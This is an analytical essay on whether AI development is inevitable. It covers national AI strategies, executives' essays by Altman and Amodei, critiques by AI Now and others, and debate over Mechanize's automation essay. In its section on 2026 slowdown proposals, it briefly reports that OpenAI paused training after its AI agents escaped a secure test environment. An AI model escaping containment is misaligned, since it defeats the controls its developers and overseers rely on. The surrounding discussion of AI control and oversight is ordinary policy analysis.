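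### Four visions of what AI is for

The German government linked AI to manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and to liberal values such as participation and self-determination. In France, Macron and his officials emphasised medicine, clean transport and early disease detection. Macron presented France as a moral guardian and drew on Descartes and the myth of Prometheus, though the Villani report also looked for sectors where French industry had an advantage.

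The first Trump administration described AI as a way to "empower the American worker" and proposed removing barriers to business to achieve this. The Chinese government saw AI as a means of maintaining social order and wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and give early warning of threats to stability.

Like the comparison of American and South Korean nuclear power, Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of national AI strategies counts against the idea that a technology determines its own social purpose. It is weaker evidence, because it covers only what governments promised, while the nuclear study compared laws and reactors as well as speeches. Countries with very different promises may still end up using AI in similar ways.

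Both the French and the Chinese visions address control, but mostly control of people through AI. Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology stops serving freedom and becomes a form of authority. The Chinese plan presented closer monitoring of society as a benefit. It also said that AI could "take the initiative in decision-making and reactions" and presented this as an improvement, although it would mean giving up some human control over the systems.

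### Unstoppable, yet steerable

All four governments promised to shape AI, though they also described it as a force that sweeps over societies, and it is hard to see what a government could do about such a force. Bareis and Katzenbach call this "somewhat inconsistent" but think it is useful to politicians, because fear of the future makes unpopular decisions easier to defend and uncertainty makes people want someone to take charge.

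Most of the inconsistency disappears because the governments deny that anyone can choose whether AI will spread, but accept that leaders can choose how. Soft determinists believe both. The documents leave open the speed of AI's spread, as in the German remark about the fast and the slow, and the question of who will lead, with American officials promising that "our great Nation remains the global leader in AI". They also leave open its purposes and safeguards, and the German strategy aimed at "freedom of action and self-determination for each and every citizen". None of the four treats taking part as optional. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complains that the aim is always to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all".

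Each government treats its rivals' investment in AI as an external fact, and its own investment then becomes an external fact for them. In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government justified its strategy by pointing out that "the world's major developed countries" were already making AI a major strategy. The next year, the German government warned its industry about fast competitors. Perhaps no single country can stop such a race, but together these governments produce much of the pressure that each describes as beyond its control. Bareis and Katzenbach quote no passage in which a government considers agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

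Bareis's dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), extends the earlier study to weapons and finds that AI is portrayed as a runaway force especially often in military affairs. Bareis examined states' submissions to United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The delegations could not agree on whether such weapons already existed. In 2018 Germany proposed that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can learn and "develop self-awareness". No known weapon could meet that test, so a ban based on it would restrict nothing. Bareis suspects that this confusion comes partly from ignorance and partly from strategy. In either case, the dramatic picture of future machines made it harder for states to agree on rules for the weapons that armies were developing.

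### How a promise could lock a country in

*Lock-in* means that leaving a path becomes so difficult that a society stays on it even if it would no longer choose it. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that national strategies can start such a process. A government promises great benefits from AI and funds the promise with public money. Companies, universities and investors respond, and soon there are institutes, degree courses and data centres whose staff depend on the programme. The investment has to show returns, and ministers who staked their reputations on growth have a reason to commit more money when results are slow. Meanwhile, other ways of solving the same problems lose funding and expert support, and people who still argue for them seem out of touch. By then AI is hard to avoid, as the government had claimed from the start. The process resembles Hughes's technological momentum, except that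 it begins with promises, before much of the technology is in place.

The fourteen documents support only the first steps, since they contain the promises and many also announce funding, research programmes or rules. For the later steps, Bareis and Katzenbach rely on earlier sociological work about how expectations guide investment in other technologies. They studied the structure of the arguments and deliberately gave less attention to budgets. They did not follow a programme from announcement to spending, ask officials whether they felt trapped by their promises, or identify an alternative that lost its funding.

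The article's summary states that the visions "yield a performative lock-in function", but its later discussion is more cautious, saying that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects". The discussion adds that governments meet resistance and unforeseen obstacles, such as patent disputes or losing power.

To test whether calling AI inevitable makes it harder for governments to change course, researchers would have to separate the effect of that claim from the effect of spending. A country that spends heavily on data centres may find them hard to abandon even if nobody called AI inevitable. Researchers could compare governments that spent similar amounts but made very different promises, to see which found it easier to change course when a project failed.

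### American policy since January 2025

American policy offers a partial test, because a new government tried to reverse its predecessor's. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy.

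Biden's safeguards lasted less than fifteen months, so they were hardly locked in, but the commitment to American leadership in AI survived both changes of president. Bareis and Katzenbach would predict that continuity, but foreign competition or the preferences of three successive administrations could explain it equally well.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) six months later. Kratsios, who had addressed the 2018 summit, was one of its three signatories. The plan's introduction says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", which it compares to the space race, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The comparison fits poorly with the view that technology follows its own course. Americans reached the Moon because their government decided to go, and the landings ended in 1972 because politicians no longer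 wanted to pay for them.

The introduction describes the benefits of AI as "ours to seize, or to lose", while the government's *AI Action Plan* web page promises that under President Trump "our Nation will win". Both assume there is a race, but only the web page presents victory as certain.

The detailed recommendations also make AI look much less inevitable than the race rhetoric does. According to the White House, the main obstacle is now the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large organisations. It lists distrust, poor understanding of the technology and complicated regulation among the causes, and calls for a federal effort to create a "try-first" culture. Hospitals and firms were evidently able to hold off adopting AI, since otherwise no such effort would be needed.

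The plan also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. States would keep the right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. This would weaken support for alternatives more directly than the process Bareis and Katzenbach describe, because a state that wants stricter rules may have to give up federal money whatever its citizens believe about the future.

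The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a particular output. It recommends a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in war. The administration urged Americans to adopt AI quickly while accepting that nobody could yet reliably predict how it would behave. It treated control over these systems as a research problem to solve during adoption rather than a condition for it.

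### New strategies in 2026

Canada's 2026 strategy is milder in tone but similar in structure. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All" in June. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), it aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It also promises 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years and a public supercomputer. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) reports that the government wants to protect workers and children from harm, but that the strategy gives few timelines or details. Canadians can debate the safeguards, but the government has already decided that most of them should use AI. The adoption target is still a choice, and the government would have no reason to set one if it believed AI would spread automatically.

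In September 2026 the American administration went further, and Trump's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) set out to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order applies its grander language to a field that includes ordinary software, which encourages the habit Winner noticed with the word "technology". The administration announced an accord with industry the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

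### Competing visions inside each country

A strategy paper records what a government wants its country to believe, but others in the country may want something else. Richter studied these disagreements through 40 interviews with experts in the United States, China and Germany, and an analysis of who took part in Twitter debates about AI. Richter concludes that the future of AI is "not predetermined by technological capability" and that groups with competing interests are still fighting over it.

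The idea of an AI race came up in interviews in all three countries, which supports Bareis and Katzenbach on this point, but it was never the only vision. In Germany, people in government, industry associations and campaign groups hoped that well-regulated innovation would secure the country's digital independence. Many businesses wanted looser rules and more cooperation across borders. Academics and others promoted a vision of AI as a tool, with a person making the final decision.

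The same picture had support in the United States among academics, campaigners, journalists and some researchers inside technology companies. One American interviewee compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. The comparison directly counters the rhetoric of AI as an unstoppable force, and it affirms human control over AI systems as well as their development. It may also be too reassuring, because a hammer never does anything its owner did not intend, whereas AI systems are hard to predict, according to the American government's own plan.

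The Chinese interviews differ most from the official strategy. Interviewees described AI as a solution to social problems such as crime and an ageing population, much as the 2017 plan had. But while the plan presents a confident state with a single project, several interviewees doubted that China could lead the field. They pointed to its dependence on foreign chips, state support that favours big companies over small inventive teams, and investors who chase quick profits.

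The forty experts interviewed cannot represent three countries, and the Chinese group included no journalists or campaigners, so opinion in China may vary more than Richter could record. The interviews also do not measure what ordinary citizens think. But they show that even specialists close to AI development do not share one national vision, which matters because an imaginary is supposed to be collectively held.

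The competing groups have very unequal resources. Governments can fund their visions, and the largest technology companies can promote theirs through several channels. Richter describes how companies such as Meta and Google develop AI, lobby on its regulation, fund research and run the platforms where people argue about it. In Richter's view, no group fully controls the debate, and governments often respond to visions that began elsewhere. Bareis similarly calls policymakers "both victims and perpetrators" of the excitement about AI.

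Some of the language of regulation has come from business. In *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance*, Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2024) analysed corporate publications from the three countries between 2017 and 2023. They found that companies had deliberately developed visions such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI made in Europe", partly by forming networks and founding institutions to promote them.

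## AI company leaders' essays on general AI

The heads of AI companies publish visions of the future too, often as essays on their personal websites. In autumn 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares the two essays and concludes that both men present AGI as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable.

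### How a forecast becomes a claim to authority

Barkett wanted two documents of the same type from the same few weeks, by competitors with different attitudes to risk. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's is at least ten times longer and full of estimates and qualifications. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that relates writers' wording and omissions to their position in society.

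According to Barkett, both essays make the same four moves. In *self-exemption*, the writer rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophetic claims. Amodei says he dislikes how AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI could defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. *Teleological naturalisation* means presenting AI as the next stage of history, as Altman does when he moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. In *qualified acknowledgment*, the writer admits a risk but leaves the optimistic forecast unchanged. *Implicit indispensability* means describing a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like the writer's, without mentioning the company's commercial interest in it.

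Together, these moves make a forecast a reason to trust the forecaster's company. If AGI is simply the next stage of history, people need not ask whether to build it, only who should guide it, and those closest to the technology seem best qualified. The word "we" supports this impression because it can mean humanity in one sentence and the company in the next. The promised benefits include cures for the sick and growth for poor countries, so anyone who wants to delay AGI has to explain why those people should wait. Barkett objects that companies, unlike governments, do not answer to voters for such visions.

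Discourse analysis cannot show whether readers accept the essays' claims. Barkett acknowledges this limit and treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, which makes them vanguard visions in Hilgartner's sense. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), an early skeptical response, set Altman's promises beside a reminder that AI "still makes things up, behaves unpredictably and costs a ton".

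### Barkett's quotations and the original essays

Most of Barkett's quotations match the originals, but some of the errors and omissions affect the argument. In one minor error, Barkett quotes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "quasi-religious", but Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms", which means much the same.

Barkett's treatment of "eternal 1991" is more misleading. Amodei uses the phrase for a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Cold War ended. Barkett reads it as a promise that AGI will make democracy's victory permanent. But Amodei says only that his preferred strategy "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and that success would be very difficult. He also sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy".

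Barkett offers a good test for distinguishing self-exemption from ordinary caution, namely whether the caution limits the claims that follow. Amodei's opening cautions do limit his claims in places, although Barkett says they do not. Amodei promises to avoid science fiction, and he leaves out the copying of human minds into computers. Later he guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but he is "very skeptical" that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time. He also says he is less confident about poverty and politics than about biology.

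Altman's essay also contains more doubt than Barkett reports. Barkett describes one sentence about "high-stakes challenges" as its single concession to risk, but the full text, which Tencent News' *奥特曼发文谈智能时代* reprints in English, has at least two others. Altman expects "downsides", including upheaval in the job market, and warns that without enough infrastructure people will fight wars over AI and it will mainly serve the rich. Barkett also says that Altman promises to put AI "into the hands of as many people as possible", but the original makes this a condition, beginning "If we want to". Barkett quotes "deep learning worked" to show that Altman removes human decisions from the story, but Altman's next sentence adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

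Barkett overlooks the best evidence for the inevitability reading, which is Amodei's statement that the basic development of AI, and many of its benefits, "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". Amodei attributes this to "powerful market forces", and his mention of them contradicts Barkett's claim that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI. But Amodei also says that the risks "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood". He therefore largely denies that people control AI's development, but affirms that they can influence how dangerous the result is.

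The original essays therefore support Barkett's argument about inevitability but not the claim that their admissions of risk carry no weight. Barkett also argues that because two competitors with such different styles make the same moves, the moves must come partly from their companies' position. Two essays are too few to show this, and Amodei published his only weeks after Altman. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Others in the industry, including the founders of the start-up Mechanize and the investor Marc Andreessen, make fewer concessions, so commercial interest alone does not produce this cautious style.

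### Enchanted determinism

Altman writes that AI improves with more data and computing power "to a shocking degree of precision", and that he can never fully take in how consequential this is. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford had already named this mixture of wonder and exactness in *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), a paper about deep learning. In deep learning, the technique behind current AI, engineers train large networks on examples instead of writing rules. Its admirers describe it as *enchanted* because nobody can fully explain how it reaches its results, and as *deterministic* because it supposedly finds real patterns with superhuman accuracy.

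Campolo and Crawford start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought modern science had "disenchanted" the world by making everything calculable in principle. Deep learning is a form of calculation, yet experts describe its results in the language of magic. Their cases include programs that beat people at board games with moves that observers found alien, and a study that claimed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Such language does little harm when it describes a board game, but it is far more serious when people believe that a machine has detected something in a face that no human can see or check.

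This way of talking protects the makers of AI systems. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a customer a loan, and the bank says the model is too complex to explain but more accurate than its staff. The customer cannot dispute reasoning that nobody can state, and would seem foolish to dispute a result that is supposedly right. Meanwhile, nobody discusses the people who chose the training data, decided what the model should predict and set the acceptable error rate.

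Enchanted determinism is about control over AI systems, while the claim that AGI must arrive is about control over their development. A company can hold either view without the other. AI systems really are partly mysterious, since engineers often cannot explain a model's output, as the American government's action plan admits. The mystery becomes an excuse when people conclude that nobody is responsible, because a company that sells a system it cannot explain has chosen to sell it. Enchanted determinism describes Amodei's view only in part. He is in awe of what AI might do, but he stresses that its effects are unpredictable and hopes that researchers will learn to inspect models for hidden biases.

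### AGI as an answer to every objection

Amodei avoids the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, thinks the imprecision makes the term useful to companies. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over all others. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change. On that reasoning, anyone who objects to a data centre's emissions is obstructing the best hope of solving climate change. People who promoted earlier technical fixes had to show how they would work, but promoters of AGI can leave AGI to work out the solution.

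AI Now thinks this also closes debate about whether to build AGI. If another company will build it anyway, no company has a reason to refuse, and governments have an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. The promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for ever more computing power, which a few large companies already control. AGI can also be a commercial target. AI Now cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

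AI Now is less convincing on the technology. To show that AGI was not close, it cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. That evidence looks weak now. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. His 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to write difficult software from scratch.

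A forecast can be true even if the company making it benefits when people believe it, just as a drug can work even if its maker profits when people believe it does. The company's interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though AI companies also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not.

But AI Now's complaint about closed debate does not depend on the forecast being wrong. If AGI is close, citizens have even more reason to ask who should control it and who should pay for it. The complaint that talk of AGI distracts people from more important matters does become weaker in that case.

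### Whether critics help the industry

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the critics. Their term "Project of AI" covers the companies and investors behind AI and the wealth, data centres and political connections they are accumulating. They argue that much public debate about AI consists of *decoys*, which hold people's attention while the project grows. The decoys are arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

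Well-meaning opponents of the industry also create decoys. From 2023, academics and charities found they had to present even critical work as relevant to AI to win funding, and this drew more people and money into the field. Designers who consult local communities about an AI system may make it fairer, but they also recruit those communities into building something they had no chance to reject. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity make it sound immensely powerful, and companies can then present themselves as best placed to prevent the disaster. Demands for regulation can also help established companies. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI developers, and Vertesi and colleagues point out that such companies often benefit from rules they help to write.

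AI Now takes a similar view of extinction warnings, saying that the people most vocal about them have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry and that they encourage the idea of an arms race with China.

Both accounts describe plausible ways for criticism to backfire, but neither measures the effect. A warning might attract some investors and frighten off others, or lead to a law that costs companies more than they gain from the publicity. Almost any criticism could also count as a decoy, including *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, a paper about AI's enormous importance presented at a conference on accountability in computing. Vertesi and colleagues give critics a usable alternative, which is to study who owns the chips and data centres and how AI companies invest in each other. But a warning that helps to sell AI may also be correct, and people need to know whether it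 is.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

During 2026, company leaders began to make requests that the inevitability reading does not obviously predict. In January, though, Amodei still sounded like a determinist. That month he published an essay on AI's risks, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and said that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The wording leaves out who is handing over that power, a group that includes his own company. He also argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

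By June Anthropic was arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake. In July senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

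On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei suggested that the US government mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

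Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), a longer version of the story, explains that the plaintiffs do not mind a company slowing down by itself but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Arguing against a coordinated slowdown, their lead lawyer also warned that AI would "spin out of human control" if private agreements between these companies governed safety.

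Amodei's proposal is compatible with soft determinism but not with hard determinism, since a technology that follows its own course would not slow down for an agreement. A soft determinist can believe that AGI is certain to come while thinking that people can choose the pace of its development. Amodei had said in 2024 that people could influence the risks even if they could not influence the technology, and a slower pace would give researchers more time to reduce those risks. Dafoe's theory fits particularly well, since the employees' statement describes companies that cannot risk slowing down alone but might do so together.

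Barkett's reading holds up less well. Barkett wrote that futures in which AGI development "proceeds at a different pace" do not appear in the 2024 essays, and expected their pattern to persist because it came from the companies' position. Within months, one of the same two men wrote a new essay about a different pace. The idea of indispensability fits better, because Amodei said the government would not need to take part in the companies' talks, which would leave competitors to settle safety questions among themselves.

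If critics treat both racing and slowing down as bids for authority, however, nothing an executive says can count against their theory. Companies' actions are better evidence, especially whether they accept limits that someone else sets and that hurt their business. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped from a secure test environment. The company had failed to control its systems, but it could still pause their development. A short pause after an accident does not show that it would hold back for long while its competitors went ahead.

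The lawsuit also shows that part of the competitive pressure comes from law. Amodei had attributed the inevitability of AI to market forces, and antitrust law helps keep those forces strong by limiting what competitors may agree to. Legislators can change that law. The plaintiffs and the executives disagree about whether a joint slowdown would be good, but both assume that companies could bring one about.

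## The Mechanize essay and the record of technologies held back

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think people can postpone the end of human work but cannot prevent it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that runs down to the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They write that this is true of technology in general, and that whatever anyone chooses now, people will develop "roughly the same technologies" in much the same order and much the same way.

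This is close to hard determinism and much blunter than anything in Altman's or Amodei's essays. It is also easier to test, because Barnett and colleagues support it with historical examples.

### The argument in steps

The argument comes down to five steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Once the earlier ones exist, someone soon makes the next, and often several people do so independently.
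2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems, so there is often only one efficient solution.
3. People can hold back a technology that has good substitutes or pays off slowly. They cannot hold back one that quickly gives its users a large advantage they can get in no other way.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely gives such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them does not.
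5. Full automation is therefore inevitable.

The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. If both are true, full automation will come even if most inventions are lucky accidents. No number of simultaneous discoveries can establish that conclusion if either step is false. The first two steps help by making it more plausible that technology in general follows its own course.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with housework. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same is true of nearly every job. They also think a country without advanced AI would fall far behind the rest, which is the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

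The Mechanize essay assumes that robots will do what their owners want. Its claim that nobody can control AI's development therefore depends partly on owners being able to control AI systems. *The Manhattan Trap* questions this same assumption in the case for an AI race.

### Whether full automation is desirable

Barnett and colleagues argue that people should welcome full automation and speed it up. They expect it to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

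This conclusion needs its own argument, because an outcome can be both inevitable and bad. Death is inevitable, for example, and most people still try to delay it. Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", so a reader who agrees with all five steps still has to decide whether to delay, by comparing automation soon with automation later, after people have had more time to prepare. The essay mostly compares automation with no automation, which makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is.

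Barnett had been gloomier about wages earlier in the year. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025), a reply published three weeks after the essay, quotes Barnett's guess that there was a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. In another post Drago quotes, Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale and that most people would share in the new wealth. Drago thinks this relies on the generosity of whoever owns the machines. He points to oil states, where rulers who do not need their citizens' labour often do little for them.

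The essay doesn't discuss any of this, although its case for hurrying depends on it. It claims that people cannot steer technology, yet they would have to control where the profits go, even after their labour had lost its value. Barnett and colleagues could reply that taxes are easier to control than inventions. But then automation is desirable only if people make good political choices.

The essay's last line shows the company's interest: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Mechanize builds simulated work tasks that AI developers can use to train agents. Drago argues that skilled AI researchers are scarce, and that someone uneasy about putting people out of work will join more readily if they believe others would do it anyway. Wyatt calls this kind of reasoning justificatory determinism.

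Drago also argues that nobody needs to work for an inevitable outcome, and compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This objection is weaker, because someone can believe an outcome is certain and still want it sooner, which is all Mechanize says it is trying to achieve. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company developing AI models that serve individual people.

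### How often people invent the same thing

Barnett and colleagues give striking examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly had already used such cases, along with technological convergence between continents, as evidence for the same conclusion.

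Scholars have collected examples of simultaneous invention for a century. (Roughly) Daily (2025), quoting the writer Brian Potter, reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922 and that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. These lists prove that simultaneous invention happens, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody counted the inventions that only one person made.

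The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that did count independent discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where scientists usually register their model of a protein before they publish it, researchers found that 2.9 percent of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. The figure for American patents is far lower, at about 0.02 percent, even if every dispute over who invented something first was a real case of simultaneous invention.

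Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2 to 3 percent, that is between 54 and 67 percent, so the typical idea would probably still be unpublished two decades later.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years drops to 12 percent. The 10 percent figure is illustrative, but the direction of the effect is well supported.

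According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton regarded solitary discoveries as multiple discoveries in which the first publication had forestalled the others. On this view, if Darwin had not published his theory first, someone else would have. Merton's evidence was that scientists worry so much about priority, which makes sense only if they expect competition. He may have been right about many cases, but his rule lets a determinist count every discovery as support, whether two people made it or one. Clancy's figures are better evidence because they could have counted against determinism.

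Wars are another test because they cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and research on the two sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had neglected. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When relations thawed, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

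Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust, but that "the positions of the branches and twigs are not". For AI, this partly supports Barnett and colleagues. Researchers have known for decades that a machine with general intelligence would matter enormously, and so many of them now work on it that no single laboratory is essential. But the essay claims more specifically that this intelligence will take the form of agents that replace workers instead of tools that help them. Counts of papers and patents cannot show whether the choice between agents and tools belongs to the trunk or to a branch.

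### Why Mesoamerica had wheels but no carts

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found people whose ancestors had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. These people had irrigation, street grids, currency, a monarch and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues see this as evidence that similar problems lead to the same solutions. They also list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently.

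Drago replies that the wheel is a bad example. People in Mesoamerica, the region that includes central Mexico and the Maya lands, put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though they had roads. The Maya paved straight causeways with limestone, one of them more than sixty miles long.

Historians often say the Aztecs had no carts because they had no large domestic animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llamas are weak evidence because they lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the Aztecs. The wheelbarrow is a better point, but a porter may manage steep or muddy ground better than someone with a cart. If wheels were of little use to the Aztecs, Barnett and colleagues would expect them not to adopt carts.

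Kelly, on his blog The Technium, distinguishes two senses in which a technology can be inevitable. The weaker is that someone, somewhere, will eventually build it, and the stronger is that large numbers of people will also adopt it. Mesoamericans invented the wheel but did not use it for transport, so it was inevitable there only in the weaker sense. Barnett and colleagues need the stronger sense for their argument, because building one working robot in a laboratory does not automate an economy.

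Their comparison also depends on describing both societies in very general terms. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had money and cities, but only the Spanish had guns, steel swords and ships that could cross an ocean, and those differences mattered a great deal after 1519.

### Solar power and the Moon rocket

Drago's best argument concerns energy. Barnett and colleagues say that governments could restrict nuclear power because people had coal, gas and oil as substitutes. Drago points out that for a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute either. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and its price fell as manufacturers made more of it. Drago says renewables supply nearly half of the world's electricity, which is too high, since the share was about a third when he wrote, but they do now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Whether a technology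 is irreplaceable therefore depends partly on what people have chosen to invest in, but Barnett and colleagues treat it as fixed in the third step of their argument.

Renewable energy is an example of the differential technological development that Dafoe recommends, since people sped up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. Drago wants to do the same with AI by speeding up systems that help people do their jobs. He proposes models that serve one person's interests, cheap models that small groups can run on their own computers, and powerful single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

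Drago thought in October 2025 that such tools had a head start, because agents were still clumsy and tools were already useful. He also expected tools to improve faster because of their larger number of customers. Most of that head start has gone. Amodei has pointed out that AI models now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. The comparison with solar power is also imperfect, because a solar panel never turns into a coal plant, whereas a company that has built an AI able to do nine-tenths of a job has strong reasons to add the last tenth.

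Drago's other main example is the Apollo programme, in which the US government reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. He says Mechanize dismisses Apollo as useless. The version of the essay online in August 2026 does not mention Apollo, though it still carries its original date. Barnett and colleagues may have removed a passage, or Drago may have been answering something they said elsewhere. His long quotation from that part of the essay has a gap, so it does not show whether the essay once mentioned Apollo.

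Apollo is evidence against the picture of a stream that only runs downhill. According to Natural History Magazine (2006), funding for the Saturn V rocket ended with the Moon missions, manufacturers' specialised machine tools were scrapped, and more than thirty years later American engineers could not have built a copy. The United States had deliberately acquired a very advanced technology and then let it go. But Americans gave up little money or military power by abandoning the rocket, so the example does not refute the third step.

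Drago argues that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because if people abandon a technology, a determinist can always say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. The criticism is fair. The essay gives no measure of advantage and sets no deadline, so any delay is compatible with eventual arrival. A determinist could repair the theory by asking how valuable a technology looked to the people deciding on it, before anyone knew what they would do. If people often gave up technologies that looked decisive at the time, that would be evidence against the third step.

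### Individuals and agreements

One person's decision can matter a great deal. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges exploded around his submarine. Other people might have prevented a war even if these two had decided differently. But a nuclear war could have set technology back by generations, and if avoiding one depended on Petrov's judgement, it is hard to argue that the future was predetermined.

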